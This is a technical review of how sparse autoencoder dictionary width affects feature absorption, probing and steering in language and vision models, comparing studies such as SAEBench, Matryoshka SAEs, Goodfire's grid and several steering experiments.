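$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth. Training therefore favours putting common, general concepts in the earlier groups. Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this in a dictionary with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32. On average, 22 of the 32 active latents came from the first 2,304 (6% of the dictionary).

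The parent and child features from the previous section show why this discourages absorption. The parent occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, and the first must also reconstruct the activation by itself. Without absorption, the first latent writes $u$ whenever the parent is present, so its reconstruction lacks only $v$ on the 5% of tokens with the child, and the first prefix has an average squared error of 0.05. With absorption, the first latent is silent on those tokens, so its reconstruction lacks $u + v$, which has a squared length of 2, and the error rises to 0.10. The full dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly in both cases.

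If the loss also includes the sparsity penalty from that example with a weight of $\lambda$, the totals are

$$0.05 + 0.30\lambda \quad \text{without absorption}, \qquad 0.10 + 0.25\lambda \quad \text{with absorption}.$$

An ordinary SAE has only the $\lambda$ terms, so absorption always lowers the loss. With the extra prefix, absorption lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

### Gains and costs of Matryoshka dictionaries

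Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It also scored considerably better than the BatchTopK SAE on SCR and TPP, and better on one-latent probing at every sparsity they tested.

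The same team compared widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, averaging over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. On almost all tests, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or held steady as width grew, while other designs often got worse. This agrees with the SAEBench results, but the two studies are hardly independent because they share several authors, the baseline dictionaries and the tests.

Despite these gains, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE. At an L0 of 40, it explains 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. At higher L0 values, the language model's loss on the reconstructions is about the same for both. Calculating five reconstructions also increases the Matryoshka SAE's training time by about 50%.

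Hedging is a less visible cost, because each prefix acts as a narrow dictionary. In the two-latent example, let the first latent's direction tilt by an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, and let the second latent fire only when the child is present. The second latent can then correct the first one's error on tokens with the child, but not on tokens with the parent alone. Ignoring sparsity, the sum of the two errors is

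$$0.40\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The sum is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees, which makes the child's share of the direction 0.12 times the parent's. The ratio was 0.24 for an ordinary dictionary with one latent, and with two latents, tilting the parent's column does not lower the loss. So in this example, the Matryoshka loss replaces absorption with about half the hedging of a narrow dictionary. That could make steering worse, because hedging changes the decoder column that an experimenter adds, whereas absorption leaves the parent's column intact.

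### Explanations for the decline with width

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting determines how results on the removal tests change with width, and that absorption may contribute. Bussmann and colleagues' dictionaries for a small model of children's stories illustrate the mechanism. With 300 latents, one general latent fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", because a separate latent represents that name. Zeroing the general latent to remove gender information would then leave that information in place wherever the text mentions Lily. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents has a latent for Lily but also keeps a general latent without such exceptions.

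The best evidence for this explanation comes from variants of the Matryoshka loss, because Bussmann and colleagues trained them at the same width and on the same amount of data. Using three prefixes instead of five, which weakens the pressure to keep general latents, improved loss recovered but worsened absorption and SCR. Giving the early prefixes less weight also worsened both. Using ten prefixes improved absorption slightly but considerably reduced loss recovered and interpretability. Absorption and SCR therefore depend on the training loss even when width is fixed.

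#### The number of latents removed

SCR removes the same number of latents at every width. Twenty latents are 0.5% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,536, so scores might fall with width only because the intervention is smaller. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at six settings, removing from 5 to 500 latents. Scores still fell with width in most designs.

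That check removes the same number of latents at both widths, so the wider dictionary still loses a smaller fraction each time. Comparing 5 latents at the narrower width with 20 at the wider one would match the fractions more closely. However, the fraction may be the wrong thing to equalise, because at a given L0 both dictionaries have the same number of active latents on a token, whatever their width. Removing 20 latents is a weaker intervention in the wide dictionary only if the concept is spread over more latents there, which is what splitting means, so the two explanations are not really alternatives.

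Removing more latents may still recover much of the loss. In their December 2024 results, Karvonen and colleagues took each dictionary's best score with 10, 50, 100 or 500 latents removed and saw no clear advantage for wider dictionaries. In the Gemma Scope comparison above, the gap is 0.11 with 10 latents removed and disappears with 500. People who select latents by hand have a reason to prefer a narrow dictionary, but width matters less when selection is automatic.

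ReLU dictionaries do not fit the pattern. Between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, their SCR scores improved but remained the lowest of any design, while their absorption got worse. This suggests that splitting and absorption are not the only influences on SCR.

#### Training on the same number of tokens

SAEBench trained dictionaries of every width on the same 500 million tokens, so the wide ones may score badly because they are undertrained. If that budget is enough for 4,096 latents, 65,536 latents would need 2.6 to 3 billion tokens by OpenAI's estimate. But the comparison already favors the wide dictionaries in compute, since training a dictionary 16 times as wide on the same tokens takes about 16 times as much.

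Undertraining should hurt reconstruction first, but loss recovered improves with width. The team also tested dictionaries with 16,384 latents at several points during training, and many scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens. They caution that longer training may still be worthwhile for wider dictionaries. Gemma Scope is a better check because Lieberum and colleagues trained its wider dictionaries on more tokens. The increase in tokens from 16,384 to 65,536 latents nearly matches OpenAI's estimate, and absorption, SCR and TPP still got worse with width. The check is weaker at a million latents, because those dictionaries had four times as many tokens as the narrowest, while the estimate calls for 12 to 15 times as many.

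More training might even widen the gap, because absorption increases with training. Chanin trained BatchTopK dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens and found that SCR with 10 latents removed fell by 0.065 per billion tokens at an L0 of 50, and by 0.033 at an L0 of 100. Undertraining therefore probably did not cause the decline in absorption and SCR scores. It could still explain why extra width improves one-latent probing so little. In OpenAI's widest dictionary, the latents that did well on probing datasets began to develop only after about 20 times the SAEBench budget.

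#### The reliability of the tests

Chanin concludes instead from the fall in SCR during training that SCR does not measure quality. He also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Dictionaries that matched the true features better tended to get lower SCR scores when the test removed many latents. TPP scores also fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

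If Chanin is right, the decline in SCR with width is weak evidence that wide dictionaries are worse. But a fall in SCR during training could be a real effect of growing absorption, since a latent that misses more cases becomes less useful for removing a concept. The case for inverse scaling is strongest on the absorption metric, which Chanin did not audit because it is meant to diagnose one specific fault, not measure overall quality.

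#### The smaller model

In Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that Pythia probably represents professions and demographic groups less robustly than Gemma does. A Matryoshka SAE can't keep a general representation of gender intact if the model has no clear one. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The evidence for the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in wide dictionaries therefore comes mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Testing a larger model could show whether the advantage grows with the model's abilities.

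## Probing 113 datasets with dictionaries of different widths

Width seems to matter less for detecting a concept than for removing one, which is what SCR measures. SAEBench's one-latent probes scored about the same at all three widths, though on only 35 tasks. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published a larger test, with 113 datasets and dictionaries of up to a million latents. Average performance hardly depended on width, but L0 and the number of latents in the probe both made a clear difference.

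### The tasks and the baselines

Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task on text. Some tasks are simple, such as deciding whether a text message is spam or a place is in Italy. Others are harder, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically entails another. Kantamneni and colleagues took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where probes on raw activations worked best. They trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per dataset.

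They wanted to know whether a dictionary helps someone who already has good probing methods. They call their procedure the "quiver of arrows".

1. They train five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and try ten settings for each.
2. They pick the classifier with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on separate test data.
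3. They add SAE probes to the set and pick again in the same way.
4. The difference between the two test scores is the dictionary's contribution.

Choosing probes by their validation scores guards against chance wins. With enough SAE probes, one will usually beat the baselines on the test data by luck, but here its result counts only if it also did best on the validation data.

### The effect of width, L0 and k

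To choose dictionaries, Kantamneni and colleagues first trained probes with every Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20, using several values of $k$. Narrower dictionaries did slightly better when averaged over datasets, $k$ and L0, but the trend had "almost 0 slope". Probes improved with higher L0 and larger $k$. They therefore kept three widths for the main experiments (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and used the highest L0 available at each.

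The flat average has two weaknesses as evidence about width. First, a probe with many latents can recover a concept that has split across several latents, so averaging over $k$ dilutes any loss that splitting causes at $k = 1$. Second, averaging over L0 is fair only if every width has a similar range of L0 values, which may not be true of public dictionaries.

The result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that probe loss falls as dictionaries widen. This may be partly because OpenAI read latents before applying TopK, which favours wide dictionaries.

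### Why L0 can matter more than width

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why a low L0 can damage a dictionary of any width. If a token has more features than the number of latents that can fire on it, the dictionary can lower its error by mixing correlated features into one latent. This is also feature hedging, but it comes from a shortage of active latents, which adding latents to the dictionary does not remove.

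A small example shows the effect. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. Each occurs alone on 10% of tokens, and they occur together on another 10%. The dictionary has two latents, enough for both features, but only one can fire on each token. If the latents write $u$ and $v$, the dictionary misses one feature whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.10. Now tilt the second latent's direction by an angle $\theta$ from $v$ towards $u$, and let it fire on tokens with both features. The error becomes

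$$E(\theta) = 0.10\sin^2\theta + 0.10\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the new error on tokens with $v$ alone, and the second is the error on tokens with both. The total is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. The second latent's direction then contains 0.62 times as much of $u$ as of $v$. The first latent's direction still contains only $u$, but the latent doesn't fire when both features occur, so it detects half of the tokens with $u$ and has an AUC of 0.75. If two latents could fire on each token, the dictionary could represent both features with no error and no mixing.

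Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern when they trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and with an L0 of 18, some did. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would mean choosing the worse one at an L0 of 5, where the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary with the correct directions had 4.88.

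They trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to find the best L0 in real models, and tested them on the same collection of probing tasks. Probing performance peaked at an L0 of roughly 200 to 250, while most of the public dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100. When L0 was too high, JumpReLU dictionaries lost less performance than BatchTopK ones, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. This smaller loss could be one reason a high L0 worked well in Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries use JumpReLU.

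These experiments held width fixed, so they do not show whether the best L0 changes with width. The best L0 might rise, because a wider dictionary has latents for more features, and more of them should be active on a typical token. In that case, comparing two widths at the same L0 would disadvantage the wider dictionary, even though matching L0 is the usual way to make the comparison fair.

### SAE probes compared with the baselines

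With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test performance, so on some of those tasks the SAE probe did worse on test data than the probe it replaced. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected dictionaries to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but on average SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in those conditions.

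The counts of chosen probes are weak evidence about the effect of width. The set contained probes from all three dictionaries, and when several tied on validation score, the rule favoured the narrowest. Ties were common with very few training examples, because many probes then had perfect scores. For mislabelled data, the team compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe from the dictionary with 16,000 latents. A replication on Llama 3.1 8B also used only one width.

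One latent in the 131,000-latent dictionary seems to show the harm expected from splitting. Latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 1.0. When the team translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, slightly below that of a latent whose description concerns laboratory equipment. The team then tested the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. It therefore seems to represent an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

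The example shows that a latent can be too specific for a probe, but not that extra width caused the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test a narrower dictionary on this task. A narrower one might have a latent for living rooms in any language, or it might have no latent for living rooms at all.

Another latent suggests a benefit of width, but again the team reported no comparison with a narrower dictionary. Latent 369585 in the dictionary with a million latents fires on ungrammatical text and reaches an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. When the latent conflicted with a label, the label was often wrong. Three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's for 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than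 logistic regression on raw activations. Logistic regression also exposed mislabelled sentences, so a dictionary was not needed to find them.

### A grid of widths and training lengths

Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* provides a more controlled comparison. It is an undated research note that was online by August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, mainly wanted to know whether lower numerical precision would reduce the cost of training SAEs. As part of this work, it trained BatchTopK dictionaries of three widths on four amounts of data, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of 100. It scored them on the same 113 tasks using probes with one, two and five latents, so large values of $k$ affect the results less.

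The table gives the average AUC for each dictionary. The last column is the average across each row.

| Width | 114M tokens | 227M tokens | 455M tokens | 909M tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853 | 0.7859 | 0.7835 | 0.7847 | 0.785 |
| 131,072 | 0.7895 | 0.7835 | 0.7918 | 0.7783 | 0.786 |
| 524,288 | 0.7775 | 0.7800 | 0.7747 | 0.7812 | 0.778 |

The scores differ by at most 0.0171, and Goodfire estimates that this comparison could not detect a difference smaller than 0.0284. The widest dictionary's slightly lower average is therefore weak evidence that greater width hurts probing.

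The result rules out a large average benefit. A probe on raw activations scores 0.9261, about 0.14 above the narrowest dictionary's average. A gain of 0.0284, the smallest that Goodfire could have detected, would close only a fifth of that gap. So making the dictionary 16 times as wide did not bring these small probes close to the raw-activation probe.

Undertraining does not easily explain the lack of improvement. The widest dictionary was trained on 909 million tokens, eight times the 114 million used for the narrowest. That is a larger increase than OpenAI's estimates call for, yet the widest dictionary scores 0.004 lower. Much longer training could still help, as it did for OpenAI's widest dictionary.

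A flat average can also hide changes on individual tasks. If a concept splits evenly into two latents and the probe uses only one, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. If this happened on 12 of the 113 tasks, the average would fall by only 0.027, just below what Goodfire could detect. Gains on other tasks could also offset such losses. The grid therefore doesn't rule out substantial splitting of a few concepts, or new latents for concepts outside the 113 tasks. It also covers only one layer, one L0 and widths up to half a million.

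### Reconstruction of unusually large activations

The same 12 dictionaries differed far more on a second test. Goodfire's training had excluded the marker at the start of each text. In Gemma, activations at this marker are nearly 14 times as long as at ordinary tokens. For each dictionary, Goodfire divided the reconstruction error at the marker by the error on ordinary tokens.

| Width | 114M tokens | 227M tokens | 455M tokens | 909M tokens |
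|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 7.98 | 14.9 | 33.4 | 147 |
| 131,072 | 19.8 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 568 |
| 524,288 | 270 | 304 | 5,508 | 2,286 |

The ratio rises with width in every column. It also rises with the amount of data, except at the end of the last row. Lower error on ordinary tokens would raise the ratio, but a comparable dictionary with 32,768 latents already explained about 81% of the variance on those tokens, so even a fourfold fall in the remaining error would account for only a small part of the 690-fold range.

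A more serious confounder is that Goodfire trained the whole grid with an optimizer that stored its running averages in 8 bits. In a separate comparison at 32,768 latents, this alone made the error at the start marker about 23 times that of a dictionary trained in full precision. Width still had an effect in full precision, where the ratio rose from 2.77 at 32,768 latents to 17.34 at 131,072. Goodfire did not report a full-precision result for 524,288 latents, so the large numbers in the last row may be due in large part to the 8-bit optimizer.

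Goodfire calls these inputs "rare" because they make up a fraction of a percent of the tokens. They differ from the rare concepts that motivate wide dictionaries, such as an obscure London borough. The measurement suggests that wide dictionaries can extrapolate badly to activations much larger than those in their training data. This could affect probes at those positions, but Goodfire measured only reconstruction. Standard probing tasks would not reveal the problem because they average over ordinary text.

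### How small a difference the benchmark can detect

Goodfire used sae-probes, a version of the 113-task test that SAEBench added after its original release. Chanin found it the most reliable of the general quality tests he audited. The smallest difference in accuracy it could reliably detect was 0.004 at $k = 1$ and 0.008 at $k = 5$, well below the thresholds for SAEBench's original probing test.

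These thresholds are much smaller than Goodfire's 0.0284, partly because Chanin scored a single dictionary repeatedly. Comparisons between widths must also allow for differences between training runs. Goodfire found that two dictionaries trained the same way differed by 0.0084 in AUC, although their explained variance differed by only about 0.0001. It concluded that most of the variation comes from fitting the probes. Chanin's results cast some doubt on this, because refitting probes on one dictionary changed its scores by less. Training runs may instead produce latents that reconstruct equally well but differ in usefulness. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different dictionaries and scores.

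Probing on the 113 tasks can reveal some differences between dictionaries. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with an L0 of 50 or 100, and sae-probes distinguished them well throughout training. When he compared four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each, he still found a small but real difference at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. At $k = 16$, a different design scored best with each seed. Goodfire's grid has only one training run in most cells, so one could easily miss an effect of that size.

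Some tasks cannot distinguish between good dictionaries, so adding more tasks does not always improve resolution. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that an SAE for Gemma 3 4B identified the language of parliamentary speeches with a score of at least 0.999 using two latents, which leaves a wider dictionary almost no room to improve. Other tasks allow shortcuts. In the dictionary with 131,000 latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic tasks, which they attribute to text length. A dictionary could therefore score well on those tasks without a latent for any of the topics.

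In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from known features, each with its own direction. SAE probes still did poorly, and L0 again controlled a trade-off between precision and recall. These results suggest that weak probing doesn't require anything unusual about language models. Even when features have the structure that SAEs assume, training can fail to find latents that detect them well.

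### When a probe uses the whole dictionary

Width can have a larger effect if the probe uses every latent. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues trained logistic regression on all the latents of Gemma 2 dictionaries to classify text for safety. In every configuration they tested, average scores fell as width grew. The decline was smaller when they replaced each latent's activation with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise.

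Overfitting is a likely reason for the decline. A probe on a million latents has a million weights to learn, while the number of training examples stays the same. Selecting 16 latents first keeps the number of weights the same at every width. *The Signs Were Always There* makes a related objection, that fitting the whole dictionary answers a different question from sparse probing and fails at large widths. The decline is a reason to select latents before training a probe, but it does not show that the individual latents of wide dictionaries are worse.

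Gallifant and colleagues also reported that SAE probes beat their baseline, which seems to contradict the results on 113 datasets. Part of the difference could come from pooling, which combines activations from many tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled activations on 60 datasets by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat a baseline that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% without pooling. The pooled share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the results need not conflict, because the studies also differ in how they selected latents and in their classifiers and baselines.

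### Training data and inference

Some other changes to a dictionary improve probing more clearly than width does. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and tested them on others. Single-latent probes improved significantly after the team fine-tuned the Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat conversations. The original dictionaries had learned from ordinary text, so they may have lacked latents for concepts specific to chat.

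Probes with five or more latents did slightly worse than a raw-activation probe on the new jailbreaks, although both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on the kind of data used for training. The team had expected a probe with a few interpretable latents to transfer better. Probes on a dictionary's reconstruction also generally did slightly worse than probes on the original activation, so the dictionary loses some relevant information. A wider dictionary might recover part of it by reducing reconstruction error, but the team reported no comparison between widths.

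In a reply to the team's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned what such tests reveal about a dictionary's quality. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes transfer much better than ordinary ones, because a probe that depends on only a few concepts need not generalise better. By the same argument, a wider dictionary could still give a more complete account of the model's concepts even though the classifiers' scores stayed flat across widths.

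The flat scores may also reflect a weakness of standard SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues' encoder-free method kept improving with width where standard SAEs leveled off. They tested it with the 113-task style of probing, at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Goodfire used. At 524,000 latents, it matched the Gemma Scope dictionaries after about 6 million training tokens, while Gemma Scope used 8 billion.

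The method differs from a standard SAE in two ways that could matter more as width grows. First, it computes latents over several steps, during which latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same activation. A standard SAE's encoder computes each latent in one step from a single direction, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that this generally can't give the exact probability that a feature is present when feature directions overlap. Second, it adjusts training so that rarely active latents learn at least as fast as common ones. In a standard SAE, rarely active latents get few useful updates, and most latents in a wide dictionary are rarely active.

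If the result holds up, the concepts that a wider dictionary could add are present in the activations, but ordinary training doesn't learn good detectors for them. So far, the evidence is a preprint from the method's developers, and its language model results come from a single layer.

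## Steering with narrow and wide dictionaries

Probing scores that stay flat as dictionary width changes are weak evidence about steering, because a probe uses the encoder while steering uses the decoder columns. A direct test would steer with dictionaries that differ only in width, and few researchers have run one. The closest is a comparison of two Llama dictionaries, which measured the side effects of steering but not whether the model wrote about the intended concept. In another experiment, a training penalty removed most of a dictionary's latents. Two other experiments used models that process images.

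### Llama dictionaries of two widths

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan steered Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, then repeated the experiment with 128,000. The model, layers, text and steering method stayed the same. At each width, Duan sampled 300 latents and added each one's decoder column to the activation at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. He then compared the model's output with and without the addition.

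Effect stability measures whether a latent changes the output in the same way in different passages. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the model's raw scores for every possible next token in passage $i$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average change over all $C$ passages. The stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\big|.$$

A value of 1 means that every change lies along the same line, and a value near 0 means that the changes have little in common.

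Collateral spread measures how many other latents the steering disturbs. Duan steered at layer 16 and used a second dictionary to read the activations at layer 20. The spread is the average number of latents, out of 1,024 frequently active ones, that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of $\Delta\ell_i$. Without the division, a latent could have a low spread merely because it had little effect on the output.

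Duan mainly wanted to predict which latents would steer cleanly without steering with each one. The predictors included how close a latent's column lies to other columns, which latents fire alongside it, and how strongly its column favours particular output tokens. Duan fitted a regression on some of the latents and used it to rank the rest, then tested the 25 latents with the best predictions ("clean") and the 25 with the worst ("messy") on 256 unseen passages. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

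| Predictors | Measure | Clean / messy, 32,000 | $p$ | Clean / messy, 128,000 | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | Stability | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.277 | 0.260 / 0.222 | 0.081 |
| Full set | Collateral | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.0001 | 0.248 / 0.293 | 0.088 |
| Geometry only | Stability | 0.216 / 0.209 | 0.332 | 0.235 / 0.250 | 0.669 |
| Geometry only | Collateral | 0.221 / 0.267 | 0.040 | 0.270 / 0.254 | 0.404 |
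| Output tokens only | Stability | 0.219 / 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.258 / 0.210 | 0.012 |
| Output tokens only | Collateral | 0.236 / 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.249 / 0.265 | 0.801 |

With 32,000 latents, the full set of predictors found latents with clearly less collateral spread. With 128,000, neither gap for the full set reached the usual 5% threshold, and only the output-token predictors found significantly more stable latents. Duan concludes that the benefit of screening became less stable at the larger width. The one significant result at that width would not remain significant after correction for six tests.

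The evidence that screening got worse is also weak. The full set's collateral gap shrank from 0.072 to 0.046, but the change has a standard error of about 0.03, by a rough calculation from the $p$-values, so it could easily be due to chance. The full set's stability gap grew, from less than 0.01 to 0.038. Across all 300 latents, the predictors still beat the simple baselines at a width of 128,000. Their advantage in rank correlation fell from 0.45 with the narrower dictionary to 0.42 with the wider one over a baseline based on firing frequency alone, and from 0.39 to 0.27 over one based on activation strength alone.

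As a crude comparison of the widths, stability averaged over the six groups is about 0.21 for the narrower dictionary and 0.24 for the wider one. Collateral spread is 0.25 and 0.26, but these are hard to compare because Duan also replaced the layer 20 dictionary, so the 1,024 latents counted were different. Stability doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the model's output. Its gain of 0.03 is small compared with the differences between models. In the same kind of test, stability was between 0.5 and 0.6 for GPT-2 small and above 0.8 for Pythia-70M, though those models also had different kinds of dictionary.

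These results don't show whether either dictionary could make Llama write about a chosen concept. Duan steered too weakly to change the next-token probabilities much, and did not assign concepts to the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to steer the instruction-tuned version of the model towards chosen concepts with Llama Scope dictionaries, but could not steer it well. Duan's two dictionaries may therefore come from a collection in which few latents are useful for steering.

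### A penalty that removes most latents

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, changed the number of usable latents without changing the nominal width. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. They used the usual loss for one version and added an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, for the other. The decoder columns had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

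With 40 active latents per token, the penalty left 1,699 live latents, about 10% of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. A likely reason for the collapse is that a latent with small encoder weights seldom ranks among the top 40, so it gets little signal from the reconstruction error while the penalty keeps shrinking it.

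To test steering, they sampled 300 live latents from each dictionary and had a language model describe each one. They added five times the latent's column while Pythia generated text, using three prompts per latent. GPT-5.1 then judged whether steering had made the text more related to the description on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference and 4 or 5 counted as a success. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of attempts without the penalty (57 of 900) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

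The numbers of attempts differ because 115 of the 300 latents from the penalised dictionary had no valid description, so the judge had nothing to compare the text with. Someone who picks latents by their descriptions could not use these 115 either. Counting their 345 attempts as failures lowers the penalised dictionary's rate to 8.0%, and the remaining difference of 1.7 percentage points could be due to chance. The doubling therefore applies only to latents with a valid description.

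Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable effective dictionary size. The penalised dictionary has a nominal expansion factor of 32, but only about 3.3 counting live latents alone. If they are right, 16,384 latents were too many for this small model, and an ordinary dictionary with roughly 1,500 latents would steer about as well as the penalised one. They did not train one, and they caution that the penalty may also affect which latents stay live, in ways that a narrow dictionary would not reproduce.

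Their explanation of why fewer latents would help is less convincing. They suggest that the penalty removes redundant directions that would otherwise interfere with steering, but steering adds a single column, so other latents cannot interfere. Removing latents could raise the average because the removed ones steered worse than the rest, or training with the penalty could give the remaining latents better columns. Only better columns would help someone who already knows how to pick a good latent.

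The penalty makes a randomly chosen latent more likely to work, but it may leave fewer working latents overall. If the success rates held for every live latent, steering once with each would succeed for about 1,040 latents in the ordinary dictionary and about 140 in the penalised one. Many of the 1,040 could be near-duplicates, but the ordinary dictionary probably still covers more concepts. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that losing so many latents is a drawback for applications that need broad coverage.

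The penalty had a clearer effect on reproducibility. The share of live latents that recurred across three random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the steering test covered only one sparsity level in one very small model.

### Amplifying every active latent in CLIP

Better reconstruction can help when steering uses all the active latents, but not when it adds a single column. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used all the active latents to steer CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding (a vector that represents the image) with embeddings of the class names.

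Their method multiplies every active latent by the same factor, decodes the result, and adds a multiple of the resulting change to the original embedding $x$. Before a final rescaling to the original length, the steered embedding is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - b) - \alpha\, e.$$

Here $b$ is a learned vector close to the average embedding, $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the embedding that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and $\alpha$ combines the two strength settings. The middle term moves the image away from the average, which exaggerates its distinctive features. This term hardly depends on the dictionary, so width matters mainly through the error term. If reconstruction were perfect, the method would reduce to subtracting an average, which does not require a dictionary.

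The length of the error term equals the length of the middle term times the square root of the normalised reconstruction error. At an error of 0.21, the error term is therefore 46% as long as the middle term, and halving the error would reduce this to 32%. At an error above 1, the unwanted error term is longer than the useful middle term.

Chatzoudis and colleagues found that steering with a narrow dictionary of 3,072 latents, an expansion factor of 4, raised the accuracy of the smaller of two CLIP models from 61.07% to 64.52% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained one dictionary on three datasets together and compared its error with the change in accuracy on each dataset.

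| Dataset | Normalised error | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.21 | +3.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.44 | +3.09 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 1.93 | −2.95 |

Steering was harmful on the bird photographs because the dictionary reconstructed them poorly. A wider dictionary might help by lowering the reconstruction error, but training a dictionary only on the bird photographs was enough to turn the loss into a gain of 0.93 points. Most arguments about width also concern a different kind of steering, in which someone chooses a concept. This method instead pushes each image further in its own direction.

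### Variation between seeds

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* tests the widest range of dictionaries among these steering studies. In it, Ihor Kendiukhov examined AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies from survey images and related data. One input is a map of where the survey's software detected objects. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%.

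The steering test measures how much of this fall an added vector can reverse. A recovery of 0% means the estimate stays at its value with the shifted map, and 100% means it returns to its value with the correct map. Kendiukhov built each vector from the latents that responded most strongly to the correct map compared with the shifted one. Every vector had the same length before he multiplied it by the steering strength, so no dictionary could do better just by producing a longer vector.

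The 15 dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents and 16, 32 or 64 active latents per input. Each width had three seeds at 32 active latents. Recovery ranged from 26.0% to 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. A random vector recovered only 13.4%, less than any dictionary, so every dictionary captured something relevant. But subtracting the average activation under the shifted map from the average under the correct map recovered 64.3%, more than 13 of the 15 dictionaries did. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, recovered between 68.1% and 73.4%.

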